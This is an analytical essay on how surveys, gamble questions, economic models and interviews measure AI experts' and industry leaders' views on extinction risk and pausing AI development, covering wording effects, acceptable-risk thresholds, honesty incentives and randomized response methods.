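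The wording of the question can also change the answers. In 1941 Donald Rugg reported an experiment in which one group of Americans was asked whether the United States should "forbid" public speeches against democracy, and 46% said yes. A comparable group was asked whether it should "allow" them, and 62% said no. Not allowing a speech is the same as forbidding it, but "forbid" sounds harsher. When Schuman and Presser repeated the experiment in the 1970s, Americans had become more tolerant of such speeches, but the wording still made a large difference. Hans-Jürgen Hippler and Norbert Schwarz later traced much of the effect to people without strong views, who reject both forbidding and allowing because both sound like taking a stand.

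Researchers could compare the stop button with a start button. They would ask half of a group of experts whether they would stop AI development, and ask the other half whether they would end a worldwide halt if one were already in force. Suppose 40% press the stop button and 30% press the start button. Support for a halt would then be 40% by the first question and 70% by the second. If the two halves are alike, at least 30% of the experts would leave things as they are in both cases. Researchers who asked only the stop-button question would count all of them as opponents of a halt.

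The comparison is imperfect because stopping a large industry has costs, such as lost jobs, that restarting it doesn't undo. Respondents might also assume that governments had good reasons for a halt already in force. And it isn't clear which answer status quo bias favors, because leaving AI development alone will change the world quickly. Some people may press the stop button because they want things to stay as they are.

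### Answers from researchers and forum readers

ESPAI's question about the best speed of AI progress, mentioned earlier, avoids some of these problems. Grace and colleagues asked about global progress over the next five years and told respondents to assume that any change in speed "affects all projects equally". The current speed was the choice of 26.9%, and the others wanted a change:

| Preferred change | Somewhat | Much | Total |
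|---|---|---|---|
| Slower | 29.9% | 4.8% | 34.7% |
| Faster | 22.8% | 15.6% | 38.4% |

The instruction removes the worry that rivals would overtake anyone who slowed down, and respondents could choose either faster or slower progress. Even so, slightly more researchers preferred faster progress than slower, and three times as many chose "much faster" as "much slower".

That is hard to reconcile with a median estimate of a 5% chance of extremely bad outcomes if researchers consider extinction 100 times as bad as success would be good. But they may care about cures as much as Bostrom does, doubt that slower progress would make AI safer, or not have connected the two questions. The survey results don't show which explanation is right, and the survey didn't include a complete stop as an option.

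Status quo bias may have increased the share who chose the current speed. In 2006, Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed testing for this bias by asking people who reject a change in either direction why the present level happens to be the best one. "Current speed" also meant the speed in 2023. AI progress has accelerated since, so someone who still prefers that speed would now favour slowing down.

Two small forum polls from 2025 offered many more options. In *Poll on De/Accelerating AI*, about 30 readers of LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about AI, voted on each proposal separately. The most popular proposal was to pause AI now if the pause is global. Pausing in one country alone had almost no support, shutting AI down for decades had moderate support, and never building human-level AI met strong opposition. The organiser thought people were agreeing with anything they considered good,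 even if it wasn't enough, so those who voted for a global pause may not have preferred it to every other option.

The Effective Altruism Forum version made people choose one position on a scale from 1 to 21. Of its 39 voters, 13% wanted human-level AI never to be built, 26% wanted some kind of pause now, and another 21% wanted a pause if a particular event occurred or a threshold was reached. Most of the rest wanted other regulation, and 5% wanted to speed AI up.

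These percentages are weak evidence of what AI experts think, or even what the forums' users think, because the voters were few and chose to take part. The LessWrong poll is still useful for comparing answers from the same small group. Its voters strongly supported a global pause but gave almost no support to a national one, and they presumably didn't change their minds about the danger between the two items.

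### If everyone else stopped

The leaders of AI companies often say that competition keeps them from slowing down, so interviewers have asked what they would do without it. At Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis whether he would advocate for a pause in developing bigger models if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause. "I think so," he said, according to Robert Wright's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). He added that he had always hoped AI developers would collaborate scientifically as human-level AI approached.

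Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* describes the question as about a pause that every company and country joined, which is a little broader than the wording Wright quotes. Either version addresses Hassabis's first objection to the 2023 letter but not his second, about chips that keep improving, so he may have had in mind a shorter or more thorough pause than the ten-year one he had criticised.

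Hassabis's answer is little evidence of how likely he thinks a catastrophe is. Chang had described the pause as a way to give regulation time to catch up and society time to adjust, so someone who expects AI to cause mass unemployment but doesn't fear extinction could also say yes. Hassabis also said at Davos that a slightly slower pace might help "get this right societally". Amodei agreed that a slower pace would be better for the world, but said it was very hard to reach an enforceable agreement.

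Transformer calls this situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all slowed down but nobody will slow down alone. Whether it is one depends on what a leader would do if the others stopped. Suppose a leader values everyone pausing at 3, everyone racing at 2 and pausing alone at 1. If racing while the others pause is worth 4 to this leader, the situation is a prisoner's dilemma, and the leader will keep racing after everyone else stops. If it is worth only 2.5, the situation is what game theorists call an assurance game, and the leader will pause as soon as the others reliably do.

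Both kinds of leader would press a button that stopped everyone at once, including themselves, because 3 is better than 2. Only the second kind would honestly promise to pause if the others did. Asking leaders whether they would press a button that guarantees coordination therefore measures something different from asking whether they would join a pause. Chang asked Hassabis only whether he would advocate for a pause.

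People who worry about AI disagree about whether lab leaders would press the coordination button. One participant in an online debate thought a change in public mood was much more likely to stop AI. He argued that clever people easily talk themselves into continuing, especially when they profit from it, and that founders tend to see themselves as the careful ones with a plan to make things go well. Such a leader might fully accept that AI is dangerous and still refuse to press the button, because they are confident that their own company will reduce the danger.

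In autumn 2026 several leaders went further than they had at Davos, but they did not call for a stop. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that developers must improve their models more slowly, and added that progress "will still seem fast". According to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), his plan includes outside evaluators with nearly the same access as employees, and coordination between governments, including authoritarian ones. Altman supported pacing but said it doesn't mean stopping. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, opposed a coordinated slowdown.

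It would therefore be wrong to report that Amodei and Altman want to stop AI. They would probably answer a stop-button question the same way as Zuckerberg. Their disagreement with him only appears when respondents can choose something between full speed and a halt.

Researchers at leading AI companies had asked for something different in a letter reported by Fortune (2026) in July. They wrote that the world lacks the tools to slow AI development deliberately, and called on the US government to support an international effort to create them. In effect, they wanted someone to build the button. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, admired this wording because it let people sign even if they thought it was too early to slow down. For the same reason, a signature is poor evidence that the signer would press the button today.

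Signing a pledge proposed in May 2026 would demand much more of an expert than saying yes to a hypothetical button. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes the pledge for employees of seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek. Each signatory would stop working on AI capabilities for at least K months if at least N employees at each company signed. The organisers would keep the names secret until then, but publish the number of signatures. The proposal leaves N and K open and suggests first surveying employees about which version, if any, they would sign.

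Signing the pledge would be better evidence of serious concern than saying yes on a podcast, because signatories could lose their income or jobs. How much better depends on N. If N is so high that the pledge will almost certainly never take effect, signatories risk very little.

A refusal would be weak evidence of low concern, whatever the value of N. According to the proposal, foreign researchers on some American work visas have 60 days to find a new sponsor if they lose their jobs, and researchers in China might face worse. Others may expect a walkout to achieve nothing, especially if companies can replace much of their work with more computing power. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 30% could decline for any of these reasons.

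## What do trolley-style gambles measure?

An expert who presses a stop button or signs a pledge is acting partly on an estimate of the danger. A gamble question is meant to remove the influence of that estimate by supplying the odds. The respondent can accept a chance *p* of extinction in return for a chance 1 − *p* of a vastly better world, or keep the world as it is. In the website's imagined global vote, *p* is 10%. Someone who puts the real risk from AI at 0.01% and someone who puts it at 60% both have to answer as if it were 10%, so their votes shouldn't reveal their own estimates. The votes should instead reflect how much better the voters think the promised world would be and how they feel about taking risks.

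A "yes" or "no" in such a vote therefore doesn't show whether the voter thinks AI is safe or dangerous.

### The largest risk worth taking

Let *U* be the value of the better world, *S* the value of the status quo and *E* the value of extinction. A person who maximises expected value accepts the gamble if

(1 − *p*)*U* + *pE* > *S*

which is true whenever *p* is below

*p*\* = (*U* − *S*) / (*U* − *E*)

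This is the stop-button threshold again, with *U* − *S* as the benefit and *S* − *E* as the loss. Only the relative distances between the three values matter, so we can set extinction at 0 and the status quo at 1. On that scale, someone who values utopia at 1.25 should accept an extinction risk of up to 20%, and someone who values it at 10 should accept up to 90%.

Both of these people would vote yes at 10%, and so would anyone who puts utopia above 1.11, so a "yes" shows very little. A "no" is more surprising because, if the voter is following the formula, they think that ending disease and making everyone richer than today's richest person would improve on the present by less than a ninth of the distance between the present and extinction. Some people may believe that, but others probably vote no for reasons the formula doesn't include.

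Even when someone follows the formula, the value of *U* reflects their attitude to risk as well as how good they think utopia would be. In the theory that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944, utilities get their numbers from the gambles a person would accept. Valuing utopia at 10 just means being willing to take up to a 90% risk to get it. A cautious person who longs for utopia could therefore end up with the same number as a bold person who finds it mildly attractive.

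The philosopher Lara Buchak has argued that a rational person may give extra weight to the worst outcomes, so the calculation should count caution separately. Suppose someone squares the probability of the good outcome, so that a 90% chance counts as 81%. With utopia valued at 10, the largest acceptable risk falls from 90% to 68%. With utopia valued at 1.25, it falls from 20% to about 11%. A single answer can't show whether a person is cautious in this way or just values utopia less.

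### Whose lives are at stake

The formula also doesn't distinguish between risking one's own life and risking everyone's. Häggström's taxi passenger could get out of the car, but in the global vote, a 51% majority would expose the other 49% to a one-in-ten chance of death without their agreement. A respondent might take the gamble alone and still think nobody has the right to take it for others.

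People also have different amounts to lose. Suppose success would give everyone fifty more years of life, and only years of life matter. Someone with five years left would go from 5 to 55, and should accept up to a 91% risk of death. A child with eighty years left would go from 80 to 130, and should accept at most 38%. They would therefore vote differently on a gamble with a 60% risk, even if they agreed about everything else.

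Counting future generations does not by itself add a reason to refuse the gamble, because they would lose everything in extinction but would also benefit from utopia. If every generation gains from success in the same proportion, including them multiplies *U* and *S* by the same amount and leaves the threshold unchanged. Future people change the answer only if their prospects differ from ours, for example because the world would eventually become nearly as good without the gamble.

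### Jones's estimate of the acceptable risk

The values placed on utopia so far have been invented. *The A.I. Dilemma*, by the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), ties them to evidence about how people trade money against survival. Economists' usual estimates imply that a year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year.

In Jones's simplest model, society chooses how long to run a powerful AI. Each year of use raises consumption by 10% and has a 1% chance of ending humanity. Jones calls his risk figures "completely made up", so the results illustrate the trade-off rather than estimate how dangerous AI is. Another year of use is worthwhile as long as a year of life is worth less than 10 years of consumption (10 is the growth rate divided by the risk). The value of a year of life starts at 6 years of consumption and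 rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less use for extra money, so society should stop once it reaches 10.

When that point comes depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks. Under logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. The value of life then rises so slowly that society should run the AI for 40 years, until consumption is 55 times higher, despite about a one-in-three chance of extinction over that period.

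Economists often assume stronger curvature. They measure it with a coefficient of risk aversion, which equals 1 for logarithmic utility. At a coefficient of 2, society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a total extinction risk of 4%. At 3, the acceptable risk is 2%. If the AI has a 2% chance of ending humanity each year instead of 1%, society shouldn't use it at all under any of these assumptions.

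The large difference between 1 and 2 arises because wellbeing has a ceiling at 2. If an average American life today is worth 6 per year, a life of infinite consumption is worth 7. The gamble formula gives a threshold of (7 − 6)/7, or 14%, so no amount of money could justify a larger risk. On the same curve, someone who consumes half the American average should accept a risk of up to 29%, while someone who consumes four times the average should accept less than 4%. A well-paid AI researcher could therefore refuse a gamble that a poor person with the same values and beliefs would accept.

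In a second model, Jones lets society take the whole risk at once. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, consumption grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite immediately, and the death rate may also halve, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the largest extinction risk worth taking.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth, longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, longer lives |
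|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (nearly logarithmic) | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

At a coefficient of 2, infinite consumption justifies a risk of 7.1% here, not 14%, because people who choose to "keep what we have" would still get richer at the usual speed, which would bring them closer to the ceiling anyway.

Longer lives make such a difference because the number of good years can keep growing even after money has made each year as good as it can. As Jones puts it, lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units". If people lived twice as long and each year were as good as now, utopia would be worth 2 and the threshold would be 50%.

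Two surveys could offer the same odds of extinction and get opposite results if only one of them mentions medical benefits. By Jones's figures, someone with a coefficient of 2 should reject a 10% risk if the prize is wealth alone, but accept it if people would also live to 200. The website promises voters both enormous wealth and an end to disease.

Jones's model also shows that giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. If AI brings only wealth, more weight on the future lowers the acceptable risk towards zero, since ordinary growth would eventually make people nearly as well off. If AI also halves the death rate, it can raise the acceptable risk above 90%, because every later generation would live longer too. This second result assumes that without AI the death rate would stay at 1% forever. If ordinary medicine would halve the death rate in a few centuries,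 someone who cares about the distant future has much less reason to gamble.

Growiec and Prettner are more cautious, finding that a planner with realistic risk aversion who can't reduce the extinction risk to zero may prefer to do without transformative AI altogether. They say this changes only if utility has no upper limit.

Jones acknowledges leaving out safety research and the option of waiting until the risk is lower. He also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, although many people would find it much worse. Someone who finds it worse should accept less risk than the table suggests.

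### Asking national security experts for their limit

In 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton considered whether the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. According to a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance had been above about three in a million. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, sought a "Compton Constant" for AI by asking people who work on national security how much risk they would accept.

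*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a survey by IST. IST sent 350 invitations through professional networks and participants' referrals, and 111 people completed the survey between April and July 2026. Of these, 87% had worked for the US government, some as generals or senior White House staff. The researchers offered participants $150 and conducted 16 of the surveys as interviews. The Future of Life Institute funded the project. In 2025, it published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe.

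Respondents were asked for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050. They were also asked for the highest risk of catastrophe that society should tolerate for what the report calls "the economic and strategic benefits of AI leadership". They chose from ranges such as "below 1%". On acceptable risk, 35% chose that range, 26% chose 5% or more, and 24% said they were too uncertain to set a limit. The lowest range is too wide to distinguish Compton's three in a million from a limit thousands of times higher.

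The best-known result is that 61% put the probability of a catastrophe at or above their own limit. This percentage covers only the 56 people who gave definite answers to both questions:

| Estimated risk compared with the person's own limit | Share of the 56 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Higher range | 45% | 25 |
| Same range | 16% | 9 |
| Lower range | 39% | 22 |

The 61% is therefore 34 people, or 31% of everyone who took the survey. For the nine people in the middle row, the risk might be slightly above or slightly below their limit. Elsewhere in the report, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that most experts believe the risk already exceeds their limit, but fewer than half of the 56 gave answers that clearly show this.

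IST's press release for the survey, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), gives the 61% without mentioning the smaller base. It also states that 33% of respondents expected AI to operate beyond human control within ten years, but in the full report, 33% is the median probability respondents gave. This confuses a probability with a share of people, as happened with the LEAP forecast of rapid progress.

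The survey still has an advantage over a stop button or an ordinary gamble question, because it collects both a credence and a limit from each person. If someone gives a credence of 10% and a limit of 1%, we don't have to guess which of the two explains their concern.

It is less clear what such a person wants. The estimate covers catastrophes caused by anyone's AI, while the limit concerns the pursuit of AI leadership. If the United States gave up that pursuit, other countries could still cause a catastrophe, so a respondent could find the risk unacceptable but think it would increase if the United States slowed down alone. Asked directly about speed and safety, 32% of respondents leaned towards safety, 29% leaned towards speed and 38% chose a balance. These percentages include people who didn't give a limit, but they are weak evidence that most of the sample wanted to stop.

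The limits are also much lower than the gamble formula gives. Ten million deaths is about an eighth of one percent of the world's population. If AI leadership made the world just 1% better, and a catastrophe killed no more than ten million people, a simple calculation based on lives would allow a risk of almost 90%. More than a third of respondents set their limit below 1%. They may have been thinking of far worse catastrophes, which the question also covers, or have seen little benefit in leadership. But many people who work in government probably think it is wrong to trade millions of lives for national advantage at any such rate.

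None of this shows what national security experts in general believe. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that the sample may contain too many people especially interested in AI risk, and the 56 who felt able to answer both questions may differ from the rest.

### From the tram to the laboratory

The British philosopher Philippa Foot introduced the tram case in 1967. In it, the driver of a runaway tram can only steer from a track where five people are working to a track where one person is. Most people think the driver may steer towards the one. Foot compared this with a judge who could have an innocent man executed to prevent a riot that would kill five people. The numbers are the same, but most people think the judge must not do it. Judith Jarvis Thomson, who named the *trolley problem* in 1976, added the case of a bystander who could stop the tram by pushing a large man off a footbridge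 into its path.

A gamble on superintelligence is only loosely similar to a trolley problem. The tram driver knows what each choice will do and decides which other people die. In the AI gamble nobody knows the outcome, and the people who might die are the same ones who might benefit, including the respondent. In both cases, though, respondents have never faced anything like the situation and don't expect to, which has worried psychologists.

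Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, tested whether people do what they say they would in such cases. They brought 192 students, one at a time, into a room with an electroshock machine connected to two cages, one holding five mice and the other a single mouse. An experimenter told each student that in 20 seconds the machine would give the five mice a very painful but nonlethal shock, unless the student pressed a button to shock the single mouse instead. The machine never delivered a shock. Another 83 students only read about the situation and said what they would do.

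In the hypothetical version, 66% of students said they would press the button, while 84% pressed it in the apparently real one. All the students had also rated, in ten ordinary dilemmas, how appropriate it would be to sacrifice one person for several. These ratings predicted what students said about the imagined mice, but Bostyn and colleagues found no significant link with what students did in the laboratory. Students who approved of sacrifice in the dilemmas did, however, feel less doubt and discomfort about their real decision.

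The data from Bostyn and colleagues don't establish their conclusion that hypothetical dilemmas have little predictive value for behaviour, though it may be right. Each extra point of approval on the five-point scale multiplied the odds of pressing by 2.14 in the hypothetical version and by 1.35 in the real one. But the plausible range for the second figure, about 0.7 to 2.7, includes the first. The timing of the ratings also differed. Students in the real version had rated the dilemmas a week or two earlier, while the others rated them just before reading about the mice and may have wanted to be consistent.

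It is also unclear whether students in the real version believed the shock would happen. On average, they said afterwards that they had been 55% sure no shock would come. Bostyn and colleagues found that accounting for these doubts didn't change the results, and most students did feel very uncomfortable. But if people doubt an experimenter even with the machine in front of them, experts may also doubt the odds in a gamble question. Someone who thinks AI has a 60% chance of killing everyone may be unable to imagine that the chance is really 10%, and vote no for that reason, in which case their credence would affect the answer after all.

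Colman, Gold and Pulford point out in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems* that they had made such comparisons in earlier experiments. One, from 2015, used real economic harm instead of shocks. How the harm came about affected what people judged to be right but not what they decided to do. In 2012, Oriel FeldmanHall and colleagues studied a more selfish choice, in which participants could earn money by letting another person receive electric shocks. People were more willing to do this when the money and shocks were real than when they only imagined them.

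In both the mouse experiment and FeldmanHall's, people caused harm more readily in real situations than in hypothetical ones, but their motives were very different. Students who pressed the button spared four mice overall, while FeldmanHall's participants made money. Neither result is a good reason to infer that experts who reject a gamble on extinction in a survey would accept it in practice.

### Two reasons for the same sacrifice

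Even people who answer sincerely may have reasons other than the obvious ones. Psychologists often call agreeing to sacrifice one person for five a "utilitarian" answer, because utilitarians want to do the most good for everyone, counting each person equally. In 2015 Guy Kahane and colleagues ran four studies to test whether people who give this answer share that aim. On the whole they didn't. People who approved of sacrifice were more tolerant of clear misconduct in business, scored higher on a measure of psychopathic traits and gave less to charity. They were no more likely than others to think that people should make sacrifices to help distant strangers.

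Bostyn and colleagues found the same link with psychopathic traits in their ten hypothetical dilemmas, but these traits didn't predict who pressed the button in the laboratory. The researchers suggest that students who pressed it were trying to reduce suffering. So indifference to victims may affect what people say about an imagined sacrifice more than what they do in a real one.

Someone who accepts a gamble on superintelligence could also have either kind of reason. One person might think constantly about the millions who die of disease each year and consider a 10% risk terrible but necessary. Another might just find it easy to be relaxed about other people's deaths in a thought experiment. Both would count as supporters of building superintelligence, but an observer would be wrong to assume that they had the same values.

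In 2014, Christopher Bauman and colleagues objected more broadly that sacrificial dilemmas are often more amusing than sobering, that they are unlike the moral situations people encounter, and that people don't think about them the way they think about real situations. The second point seems especially relevant to AI, because nobody will offer an expert a single vote with known odds. Real decisions about AI come in small steps, such as whether to release a model or test it for another month, and the people who make them disagree about the risk at each step. An expert who would reject the single gamble could still approve every one of those steps.

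### What dilemmas are for

Białek, Turpin and Fugelsang (2019) reject the idea that hypothetical dilemmas tell us little. One good reason to defend such dilemmas is that philosophers didn't design them to predict behaviour. Foot was looking for the principle that distinguishes the driver's case from the judge's. She needed artificial cases because a real judge who frames an innocent man also risks discovery and damages trust in the courts, and either could explain why framing him seems wrong. By removing these complications, she could ask whether the act still seemed wrong.

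On this view, it is a mistake to ask one question and treat the answer as a forecast or a complete statement of someone's values. Foot needed two cases and learned from the difference between them. An interviewer could do the same with AI by offering an expert the 10% gamble twice, once assuming that every adult on Earth had agreed to it and once assuming that 51% had. If the expert accepts the first and refuses the second, consent matters to them, which is worth knowing even though no such vote will ever take place.

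## Do experts say what they believe, and act on it?

An expert can have a settled credence, understand the question and still answer with a different number. The motives for doing this are mostly ordinary, and some raise the number while others lower it.

### Reasons to go higher or lower

An expert who puts the risk at 5% might say 20% because governments are ignoring the danger and 5% is easy to dismiss. People who work among worried colleagues may raise their estimates to fit in. Those who sell AI may benefit from an alarming number if investors take danger as a sign that the technology is powerful.

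Experts have other motives for giving low numbers. Some fear that a high number would cause panic, or make governments race for such a powerful technology. A scientist who calls a new danger likely may also sound like a crank, whereas calling it unlikely but worth attention sounds sober. Concern for reputation can raise an estimate too, since someone who privately thinks the risk is zero may say 1% to seem open-minded.

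Employers may want their staff to keep quiet. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Zuckerberg met Elon Musk in 2014 hoping to get him to tone down his warnings, because Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook were putting the world at risk. When Hinton left Google in 2023, he said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company. Lawyers could also quote an executive's warning in court as evidence that the company knew of a danger. But staying silent isn't always legally safer, because companies that sell shares to the public must tell investors about serious risks.

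Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, argue that a sensitive topic distorts an answer only when four conditions all hold. Respondents must have some person or group in mind, think that person or group could find out or infer their answer, believe a particular answer is preferred, and expect to suffer for giving a different one. A podcast guest whose boss is listening may well meet all four. The second condition should fail in an anonymous survey if respondents trust the anonymity.

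A MIRI researcher and an Nvidia engineer have different colleagues in mind, so we can't correct a survey by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. Suppose half of a sample thinks the risk is 20% but says 10%, and the other half thinks it is 5% but says 15%. The mean is 12.5% either way, so we can't tell from it that everyone has misreported, and the more worried half appears less worried.

### Private and public opinion

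The economist Timur Kuran uses the term *preference falsification* for misrepresenting what you want because of social pressure. In his 1995 book *Private Truths, Public Lies*, he argues that when people choose what to say in public, they weigh its effect on the outcome, its effect on their reputation and the discomfort of hiding what they think. One person rarely changes the outcome, so the choice usually depends on the other two. Kuran applies the same idea to beliefs about facts.

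His theory explains how public opinion can change suddenly while private opinion hardly moves. Suppose ten researchers all privately think AI is dangerous, but most will say so only after others have. One will speak even if nobody else has, the next needs one other person to have spoken, the next needs two, and so on up to nine. The first researcher speaks, which is enough for the second, and soon all ten have spoken. If the second had needed two others instead of one, only the first would ever have spoken. An observer would hear ten researchers say AI is dangerous in one case and only one in the other, though all ten believe it in both. Blair and colleagues mention that some accounts of the fall of the Berlin Wall have this form. Small protests in Leipzig showed East Germans how many others shared their dislike of the regime.

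The wave of public warnings from AI researchers in autumn 2026 might therefore mean that the researchers had become more worried, or only that it had become easier for them to say so.

One person who commented on Rob Bensinger's 2021 survey recalled responding to such pressure. In two conversations with people who seemed likely to find high numbers off-putting, the commenter gave unusually low probabilities that transformative AI would arrive within ten years, and only noticed afterwards. In an earlier survey, the commenter felt uneasy about answering 65% when reputable colleagues might say 10%, but gave the true figure, believing the survey was anonymous. This is only one person's memory, but it fits the theory that people adjust their answers when someone can hear them.

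Bensinger suspected that his own respondents might have felt pressure to give higher estimates because they knew he considered the risk high. He also found a large gap between the estimates of MIRI and OpenAI staff. This could arise if people adjust their answers to suit their colleagues, but the gap could be just as large if everyone was honest, because people also choose employers who share their views and learn from those they work with.

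### When honesty is the best strategy

Respondents may also misstate a belief because they hope to change a decision. In *Incentive and information properties of preference questions*, Carson and Groves (2011) call a question *consequential* if respondents think their answers might influence a decision they care about. If a question is inconsequential, every answer serves the respondent equally well, so standard economic theory does not predict what people will say.

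Consequential questions don't guarantee honesty either. Carson and Groves showed in 2007 that honesty is always the best strategy only under quite narrow conditions. The standard case is a single yes-or-no question about a public project that everyone would have to help pay for, where a "yes" can only make the project more likely. Each person's best answer is then "yes" if they want the project at that price and "no" otherwise.

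Adding a third option can give experts a reason not to choose the one they like best. Suppose an expert likes a worldwide pause best, the status quo second and a pause in one country least. If the expert thinks the worldwide pause has no chance, choosing the status quo is the best way to block the national pause. A survey would then count a supporter of a worldwide pause as an opponent of pausing.

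A podcast guest's answer to a stop-button question won't stop anything, but it can influence the audience, so the sensible strategy is to choose whichever of the two answers sends the better message. A question about P(doom) leaves even more room for strategy, because respondents who want stricter regulation can pick any number. A few people who answer 90% to get attention can raise a survey's mean substantially without moving its median. This is one reason to trust ESPAI's median more than its mean, though some people who gave very high numbers surely meant them.

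Carson and Groves stress that strategic answers can still be informative if we know the direction of the incentive. If someone with a strong incentive to exaggerate the risk puts it at 1%, their credence is probably no higher than that. But people disagree about whether the heads of AI companies have an incentive to overstate the risk or to understate it.

### Are the warnings a sales pitch?

Critics of the AI companies say that talk of extinction is marketing, because it makes the companies' products seem powerful and therefore valuable. Some add that it distracts from the harm AI does today, or encourages regulation that would burden smaller rivals.

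The best evidence for the charge is that companies' lobbying doesn't always match their warnings. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, New York State Assembly member Alex Bores accuses tech companies of a "long history" of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He points to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states.

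Critics can also point to Altman's record. In February 2015 he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and later that year he co-founded OpenAI with a mission to make AI safe. By late 2023, when the company was a commercial success, he said he didn't think we would all go extinct. A cynic would say he used the fear to attract money and talent, then dropped it when it might have led to regulation.

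For years, most of the biggest sellers of AI played down fears about it, which is some evidence, though limited, that fear doesn't sell AI. Asked in 2016 whether fears of an AI takeover were valid or hysterical, Zuckerberg chose "more hysterical". Jeff Bezos called the idea overhyped in 2018, and Huang compared AI to a microwave oven. The evidence is limited because a start-up and a giant need different things. In 2015 OpenAI had to recruit scarce researchers, some of whom cared a great deal about safety, whereas Facebook had more to lose from new laws. Altman's change of tone doesn't settle whether he was sincere, since a sincere person under commercial pressure might soften in the same way.

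Statements that a sincere person would make and a marketer wouldn't are better evidence. When Hubinger put the risk of extinction above 10%, he added that Anthropic has no plan yet to solve alignment for superintelligence and is "not clearly on track to" do so. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. A marketer might boast that a product is dangerously powerful, but would hardly tell customers that its maker doesn't know how to control the next version. Hinton, who has no AI product to sell, gives similar warnings.

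The marketing charge is therefore probably wrong about what most of these people believe. It more plausibly explains which sincere beliefs a company chooses to publicise, and when.

### What employees say anonymously

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several felt that executives no longer understood how serious the risks were.

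Anonymity protects these people from their employers, so they had less reason to play down the danger. But those who talk to a reporter are probably more alarmed than those who don't, and "many" could be a small fraction of two large workforces. The report is also about whether particular models are safe to release. It gives no probabilities of extinction, and someone could oppose releasing a model because it helps hackers and still think the risk of extinction is near zero.

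The clearest difference between the anonymous and named statements is in what employees said about their bosses. The anonymous statements about the technology are not much more alarming than what Hubinger and Pachocki had published under their own names. If this pattern is general, loyalty and fear distort what employees say about their company more than what they say about AI. Jacob Coxon criticised both companies by name as he announced his departure from Anthropic.

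The companies' replies were predictable. OpenAI's spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic's said the company may hold back even when that is costly.

### Questions that hide the answer

Survey researchers can protect respondents with more than a promise of anonymity. In a *list experiment*, respondents say how many statements on a list are true of them, without saying which. A random half see one extra, sensitive statement. If people answer honestly and the extra statement doesn't change how they treat the others, the difference between the two groups' average counts is an estimate of the share of people for whom the sensitive statement is true.

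Blair and colleagues give an example from Kenya after the 2007 election. The ordinary list had four items, such as having met a politician personally. Some respondents saw a fifth item, having voted for a party or politician because of a gift of money. The average count was about 1.73 without the fifth item and 1.96 with it, which suggests that nearly a quarter of voters had sold their votes. Far fewer admitted it when asked directly.

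A researcher could add "I think AI is more than 10% likely to cause human extinction" to a list of harmless statements about academic life. However, the other statements add a lot of noise. Blair and colleagues calculate that a list experiment typically needs 28,000 people to be as precise as a direct question to 2,000. At that rate, a list experiment with ESPAI's 2,778 participants would be about as precise as a direct question to 200.

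*Randomised response*, which Stanley Warner proposed in 1965, uses chance to hide each person's answer. Suppose 1,000 AI researchers each draw a card that nobody else sees. Seventy percent of the cards have the statement "I put the risk of extinction above 10%", and the other 30% have "I put the risk of extinction at 10% or less". Each researcher says only whether the statement on their card is true.

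Let *P* be the share of cards with the first statement, *π* the share of researchers who put the risk above 10%, and *φ* the share who say "true". *Some Questions on Randomized Response Technique* (2017) gives the relation

*φ* = *Pπ* + (1 − *P*)(1 − *π*)

which we can solve for the unknown share:

*π* = (*φ* − (1 − *P*)) / (2*P* − 1)

If 460 researchers say "true", then *π* is (0.46 − 0.30) / 0.40, or 40%.

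A colleague who overhears a researcher say "true" learns fairly little. The chance that this researcher puts the risk above 10% rises from 40% to 61%, since the researcher may have drawn the other card. The price is again precision. The standard error of the 40% is

√(*φ*(1 − *φ*)/*n*) / (2*P* − 1)

With *n* = 1,000, this is 3.9 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for a direct question that everyone answers honestly. The survey would need about 6,500 researchers to get down to 1.5.

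DRZE's *Randomized response*, a page by a German bioethics centre, describes another version, in which researchers studying doping among top athletes told some participants to say "yes" whatever the truth. This protects athletes who dope, but it doesn't hide a "no", which is always the participant's own answer. Warner's cards would suit AI experts better, because some may want to hide a high estimate and others a low one.

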